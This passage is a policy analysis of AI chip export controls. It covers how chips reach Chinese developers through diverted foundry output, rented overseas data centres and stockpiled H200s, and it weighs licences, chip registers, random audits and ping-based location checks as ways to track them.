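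In practice, some dies fail during assembly, and the Chinese foundry SMIC also made some dies. But much of the capacity that ChinaTalk counts as domestic probably came from Taiwan. TechInsights later also found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

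The dies crossed a border, but customs officers would have seen only processors going from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese chip designer. TSMC could see far more from its order book. It had the design, and as TechSpot points out, this was an expensive AI part for such a small customer. Each die in the 910C covers about 665 square millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80, and two to three million dies would take at least 25,000 to 38,000 wafers.

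In a Reuters story carried by the South China Morning Post, two people said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. In November 2026, the United States stopped letting foundries rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. Morales (2026) describes the first effect of that rule in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*.

### Cooling towers in Inner Mongolia

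A large domestic cluster is still visible in satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used such images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. One group of buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Another four had enough for 286 megawatts in total, and three of these seemed to be running. One image showed water vapour above a tower, and another showed coloured ghosts around the fans, which meant the blades were turning.

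The photographs could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from the models Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that about 113,000 chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the images are much better evidence that a large AI site exists than of its exact computing capacity.

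Huawei built its Horinger campus openly. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an official ceremony preceded the land clearing in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so an analyst who knew where to look had 20 months' warning. The builders of a secret project would skip the ceremony and could divide the cooling equipment among several ordinary-looking sites.

A campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia is larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Colossus 2's, and projects 388,000 by late 2027. The campus probably uses Huawei chips too.

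Weaker chips also make a domestic cluster easier to spot, because it needs more power to provide the same computing capacity. Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's hardware would take around 2,300 megawatts and nearly 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

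Announcements about power can therefore make computing capacity seem larger than it is. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. A full gigawatt at Horinger's ratio would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents. But the article describes clusters of 10,000 chips, and each cluster would provide under 8,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were 910Cs.

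DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Each chip has about half the speed of an H100, so the order would provide about as much computing power as Horinger already has. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

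### Hard drives to Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, which would be 2,400 chips if each server had eight. Malaysia's import records might have included the servers, but under the importer's name, and China's records would not have shown that a Chinese company was using them. Sending the same data over a connection of one gigabit per second would have taken about a week, so other companies may not need to carry drives abroad.

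ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than they have from any other source. This is also the least certain of its estimates, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It includes known projects and an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would give a figure.

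The million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites, which is a reason to doubt that these chips are suitable for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts it for a different reason, the delay in sending data between China and other countries. That argument is weak because the heaviest traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and the engineers in Malaysia had brought their data with them.

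American rules are stricter about selling chips to Chinese companies than about renting to them. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), guidance of 31 May 2026 requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether such sales had ever been allowed without a licence. The guidance does not cover a company without a Chinese parent that buys the chips and rents them to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk described controls on remote access as weak to non-existent in spring 2026, when Congress had not yet enacted the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to tighten them.

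The best evidence of renting is in the provider's contracts, payment records and usage logs. ChinaTalk found some of its projects through public tender documents, but a private customer does not need to publish a tender.

### 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong

Lawfully bought chips have the clearest import trail, but a new use or user may not add to it. At Colossus 2, where no secrecy is involved, SpaceXAI owns the chips and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor among the users. A cloud company could likewise move chips from serving customers to training a model for a government without any hardware crossing a border, and its electricity bill might hardly change. Outsiders would probably learn of the change from staff, or from customers who had lost their capacity.

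The H200 is the most important case for China. The United States barred its export there until 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell it to approved customers. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but the Chinese government was holding back imports to avoid depending on American technology. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

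ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments of Nvidia H200 chips to China in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company is allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that Hong Kong cannot power them.

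In November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the stockpile reached Hong Kong in less than four months. At the H100's release price, the stockpile would be worth about $20 billion, so the arrivals should be easy to find in Hong Kong's import figures. Moving the chips to the mainland would create another customs record, unless somebody smuggled them. Neither record would show how the chips were being used a year later.

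ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Each card is weak enough to comply with American export limits. Import records would show a very large purchase, but not whether the buyers meant to use the cards for one project or thousands.

### Chips from before the restrictions

China also has chips that it bought before the United States restricted those models. ChinaTalk's estimates include the following.

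| Chip | When China could buy it freely | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Various dates | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk is more confident in this figure than in its others because the sellers are public companies whose filings give a good indication of sales to China. Old customs records could show when the chips arrived, but not any later transfers between Chinese companies.

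The stock is less useful for a single large cluster than its size suggests. It is spread among many owners, some of the A100s are six years old, and an unknown number have failed. Nearly half the capacity comes from H20s, which run finished models well but are slow at the arithmetic needed to train them.

### Who could reach a million H100-equivalents?

China's quickest way to build a much larger cluster is to use the H200s in Hong Kong. All 600,000 in one place would have slightly more than half the capacity of Colossus 2 and nearly five times that of the Ulanqab campus. Combining them would require Beijing's permission, about 420 megawatts for the chips alone, and owners willing to pool them. Domestic chips would attract less attention at the border, but Huawei would have to send more than a year's output to one customer.

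Other countries cannot rely on Huawei for now, because it has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad until it can meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A government without a chip industry could rent capacity or take over a foreign company's data centre on its territory. A takeover in a country like Malaysia could provide many chips at once, though the owner would notice.

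A private group with enough money would find renting easiest. Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 shows that a company can obtain computing on this scale without owning the chips, but few providers have that much to rent. A group that wanted to stay hidden would have to deceive one of them, or split the work among smaller providers and lose much of the advantage of a single cluster.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would pass 2 million H100-equivalents in about March 2027, and the Hong Kong stockpile would then equal little more than a quarter of the largest site's capacity.

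## Would licences, chip registers and location checks close the gaps?

In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to five more countries, and for chips in foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing capacity to Chinese companies. Malaysia has controlled exports of such chips since July 2025. These rules improve records of who is supposed to receive the chips. Checking whether the chips stay with them would take a register, inspections or location checks, and neither country requires these for AI chips in general.

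### Licences for five countries

The five countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes them as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and lets the Commerce Secretary add others. It took effect on 19 November. Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries or to transfer them within one. A resale between two Malaysian firms crosses no border, so it leaves no customs record, but it should now produce a licence application. Moving servers between two buildings of the same company might not, because American export law defines a transfer as a change of user or use.

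The application goes to BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing office. Like other licence files, it is closed to the public, and the importing country's government doesn't automatically receive a copy.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the new licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports or transfers chips to them has to file reports instead. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that this could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data-centre operators in Thailand. The exemption makes some sense as a way to save officials' time, since large American cloud companies have a lot to lose from smuggling. But being based in the United States doesn't guarantee that a company is honest. Hao Global was based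 in Houston, and prosecutors allege that a property company in Tampa was a front. How well the reports prevent smuggling depends largely on how carefully BIS reads them.

The list of countries also leaves other routes open. C4ADS traced restricted chips through Vietnam and India, which are not among the five. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A smuggler willing to describe servers as "adapters" won't apply for a licence. The requirement is more useful against suppliers who would rather not ask who will use the chips, because they now have to name an end user and can be prosecuted for a false answer.

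### Renting above 758 H100s

The same rule covers renting computing capacity, which previously left American officials with very little to examine. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the old position to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export.

A company now needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

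$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

The limit is about 95 eight-chip servers. The Chinese company whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia had rented about 300 servers, which would be more than three times the limit if they held H100s. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their commercial recommendation systems.

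Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer among its own linked buildings. The customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, though this would work poorly for a single large training run. Renting through a front company in Singapore would hide the customer better. To detect this, the provider would have to find out who owns the company, a check the rule expects data centres to make. The most useful new record may therefore be the provider's own file on its customers, which BIS would normally see only through an application or an investigation.

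### Malaysia's permits and its missing list of importers

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower. It requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that the chips are for an activity connected with weapons of mass destruction. A dealer selling servers to a Chinese internet company could truthfully deny any such suspicion.

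The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners noticed this in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) and was unsure how the ministry would apply the rule. In its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, MITI tells exporters to submit a form whenever their product meets the technical specification, which suggests a broad reading. Malaysia also described the measure to the World Trade Organization in July 2026 as a licensing requirement for AI chips, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). An exporter would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, though a defence lawyer might argue for it.

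The form records the chip's model, the quantity, the end user's name and address, the ports, the carrier and the final destination. It also covers free zones, whose trade ordinary export statistics may omit. It doesn't include serial numbers, so an official who later found one of the servers in Shanghai would struggle to match it to a form. Exporters email the form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which decides whether they need a permit. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $4.8 million), less than half the value of the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. Individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years.

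The rule does not cover imports. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia wants the United States to name the importers and could use the names to track shipments in a public registry.

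The complaint is only partly convincing, because reporters had found Megaspeed's imports in Malaysian customs data a year earlier. But finding every importer this way is slow, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers. BIS will receive many of the importers' names through licence applications and could share them with Malaysia.

### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking where exported chips are after the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By early December it was not yet law, but negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists it as one of three chip-security measures being considered for inclusion.

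*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check in the chip or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The bill as introduced in 2025 would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

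| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | New record | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for five countries | In force | Application naming the end user, or a report for exempt American firms | BIS |
| US licence for chips used in large-scale renting | In force | Application, and the data centre's checks on its customers' ownership | BIS for the application; the data centre for the rest |
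| Malaysian export control | In force since July 2025 | Form with model, quantity, end user and route | MITI |
| Chip Security Act | Under negotiation | Evidence of where chips are after export | Depends on the method; Commerce would receive reports of diversion |

### How a chip register would work

A register would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its current owner and location. Registration would begin at the factories that package the chips, because there are few of them and each chip leaves only once. The server maker would record which chips went into which server. At each later sale, the seller and the buyer would both report the transfer, and the register's operator would investigate if only one did. Owners would also report moving a chip to another site, and would have to prove it if they scrapped one.

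With a register, the unaccounted-for chips would be listed individually, rather than estimated by subtracting a count of servers from an import estimate. Finding an unregistered chip would also be useful, much as finding an unapproved transducer in Iran would have been under the 2015 procurement channel. For the Shanghai loan papers, an up-to-date register would have shown reporters, or at least the government, who first bought the rack.

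Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* points out how hard it is to account for millions of chips at every stage of the supply chain. The difficult part is getting honest reports of transfers. A register could handle the roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025, since some countries register more cars than that. But a front company could report that it still owned a server it had sent to China, and the false entry would go unnoticed until someone asked to see the server.

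A printed serial number isn't enough to identify a chip either. Wang Ping had the serial numbers removed from pressure transducers bound for Iran, and a smuggler could stick a real server's label on a dummy. A chip can instead hold a secret cryptographic key in its circuits. An inspector sends it a random number, and the chip returns a reply that only a holder of the key could calculate.

### Choosing servers at random

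Inspectors don't need to count every chip in a data centre. They can take a random sample from the register and ask the operator to produce those particular servers. If a share *f* of the registered servers is missing and the inspector asks for *n* of them, the chance of choosing at least one missing server is approximately

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *f*). The table applies this to an operator with 17,000 registered eight-chip servers, or 136,000 chips, the number Megaspeed reportedly imported.

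| Chips missing | Share of the stock | Servers to request |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1,360 | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 6,800 | 5 per cent | 59 |
| 50,000 | 37 per cent | 7 |

The sample depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Large-scale diversion is therefore cheap to detect, while catching somebody who sells one server in a thousand would require nearly 3,000 checks. (The formula slightly exaggerates the larger samples, because it ignores the fact that an inspector wouldn't choose the same server twice.)

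The inspector has to choose servers from the register, because a sample taken from the data centre floor can't include missing ones. If Supermicro's auditors had picked 59 serial numbers from the company's sales records and asked its Thai customer to switch those servers on, the alleged deception with dummy servers would have been very hard to maintain.

Some servers will be missing for innocent reasons. If 1 per cent are away for repair, a sample of 299 will include about three of them. Inspectors could give the operator a day or two to produce each missing server, which is too little time to bring one back from China. They would also have to arrive at short notice. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes this point about the Chip Security Act, because its word "periodic" would allow audits on a predictable schedule.

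### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification can be much cheaper than a visit. In the ping-based version, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

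$$d_{\max} = \frac{300\,t}{2} \text{ km}$$

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a query to a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away, and receives a reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip isn't in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the real margin is wider.

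A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in southern China, or in Kuala Lumpur on a badly routed connection. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast reply confirms that the chip is somewhere permitted, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate. The method also works poorly near borders. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are so close that ordinary network delays could hide the difference between them, which matters for the H200s that have to stay outside mainland China.

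IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged delay-based methods the most promising because they are harder to fake than GPS, although much less precise. It recommended combining them with a central register, without which nobody would know which chips should have replied.

The weak point is the secret key. A smuggler who extracted it could have an ordinary computer in Johor reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each request to Shenzhen, and the extra delay would reveal the forwarding. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The missing replies would be suspicious, but hundreds of thousands of lawful chips in Hong Kong warehouses wouldn't reply either, so the authorities would need to know which chips had been installed.

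American authorities already use a simpler method, secretly putting location devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device can reveal a route that isn't in the shipping papers, but only if it stays with the goods. In the Supermicro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.

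### CSET's comparison of five methods

The most thorough recent assessment is a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026) interviews Feldgoise about it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, ping-based checks and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks around it. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

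Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. Dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case could easily pass a video inspection.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The comparison strongly supports trying ping-based checks first, but it doesn't establish that they are cheap or that they find most smuggled chips. Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET would initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, with physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

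The American government might have little trouble making the tracking technology available. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the safeguards in the Chip Security Act, though the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had publicly called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia already offers customers a chip-monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which could indicate the country the chips are in.

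### What an international agreement could add

Beyond American export controls, researchers have studied how governments could check an international agreement to limit AI development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods of detecting unauthorised training or data centres. It groups customs data with satellite images and energy monitoring, as methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. It puts chip location tracking in a separate group, because that depends on rules for the hardware. Customs data is not among the six main approaches proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which use security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers.

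That is a reasonable role for customs data, given how it has performed so far. The data would be much more useful under an agreement in which each country declared its stock of chips and its data centres, because inspectors could then compare the declarations with the trade records, as they did in Iraq.

The nuclear system already combines several such records. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share control lists and refusal notices. Most countries have also added the Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements with the IAEA. It requires a government to report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment to the IAEA every three months, including the quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing government to confirm the delivery. This requirement does not cover dual-use goods such as pressure transducers.

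| | Nuclear equipment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the control list | A group of exporting governments | Mainly the United States; Malaysia's list uses the same main threshold |
| Licences | Each exporting government | Mainly the United States, including for many chips made elsewhere |
| Shared refusals | Among the group's members | No comparable system |
| Exports reported to an international inspectorate | Specialised equipment, every three months | None |
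| Importer's confirmation | The IAEA can request it | None, although Malaysia has asked the United States for importers' names |

A chip version of the Additional Protocol would be fairly simple to write, because governments would have to report one kind of product from a handful of designers. Taiwan could report the chips that leave its factories, Malaysia could confirm their arrival, and a joint inspectorate could compare the numbers within months. The larger obstacle is that China has little reason to help the United States enforce controls meant to keep chips out of China. China might cooperate with an agreement that also limited American data centres.

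### The burden on buyers and inspectors

Licences also delay honest customers, who may buy elsewhere. Malaysia's 30-day notice is probably tolerable by itself. For a $360,000 server, a month's delay costs about $2,400 in interest at 8 per cent a year, although a data centre waiting for the server could lose more in rent. An unpredictable American licence is a bigger problem, because a company can't plan a building around chips it may never receive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports without accepting more smuggling. That depends on BIS relaxing its licensing once the checks work, and the November rule doesn't commit it to doing so.

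Inspections also need staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Sampling chips reduces the work, which then depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects. Three teams, each making two visits a week, could make the 234 visits needed to inspect every project twice a year. Following up suspicious results and finding undeclared sites would take more time.

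A government can refuse to admit inspectors, and China would have no reason to let American officials look for smuggled chips in Shanghai. Ping-based checks can be done from abroad, but only if the data centre leaves the chip connected. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a worse status under American export law. The threat of these penalties may work on Malaysia, which values its semiconductor trade with the United States, though Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said he won't accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing there. None of these measures would cover Huawei's chips inside China.

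Chips already sold are a serious gap at first. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act in December and Commerce used the full year it allows, at least 45 million H100-equivalents would predate the location-check requirement, counting the world's stock at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's expected output in 2026. A software update might let some of those chips respond to location checks, but their owners would have to install it, and smugglers' customers presumably wouldn't. The old stock will matter less as faster chips replace it, but that helps little if the concern is a cluster in 2027.

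### Whom the tracking would watch

A location check could create a new security weakness if it let outsiders send commands to the chip. CSIS asks whether foreign buyers would keep trusting American hardware with such controls built in. The check only requires the chip to reply to a message, so designers could leave out any ability to read data or switch the chip off. Buyers would still have to trust that designers had left these abilities out, and independent testing of the software would help.

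The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says ping-based checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. This seems right for location alone, since a result accurate to a few hundred kilometres reveals less about a data centre than its own website does. A chip register would reveal much more. A competitor could use it to work out a company's computing capacity, and a hostile government could use it to choose targets. These risks are a good argument for letting inspectors see more than the public, and against the public registry that Malaysia might create, at least if it gave exact addresses.

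Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location means little unless we know who uses it. A chip in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is correct, but it is a reason to pair location checks with the new rule on renting rather than drop them, because chips smuggled into Shenzhen would be in the wrong place whoever used them.

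Nearly all of this tracking applies to chip makers, dealers and data-centre operators. A person who uses a chatbot doesn't own the chip that runs it, so their name would be in neither the register nor the ping records. There are exceptions. For example, Malaysia's control covers any processor with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300. A shop exporting these cards could therefore have to fill in the same form as a company exporting AI servers.

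The rule on renting affects users more directly, because a data centre has to know which of its customers have Chinese headquarters or parent companies. The limit of 758 H100s is far above what an individual or a university laboratory normally rents, but a data centre can't add up its Chinese customers' use without first identifying them, so it may ask small customers for ownership papers too. A regulator could reduce that burden by exempting small accounts, as long as data centres watched for one buyer opening hundreds of them.
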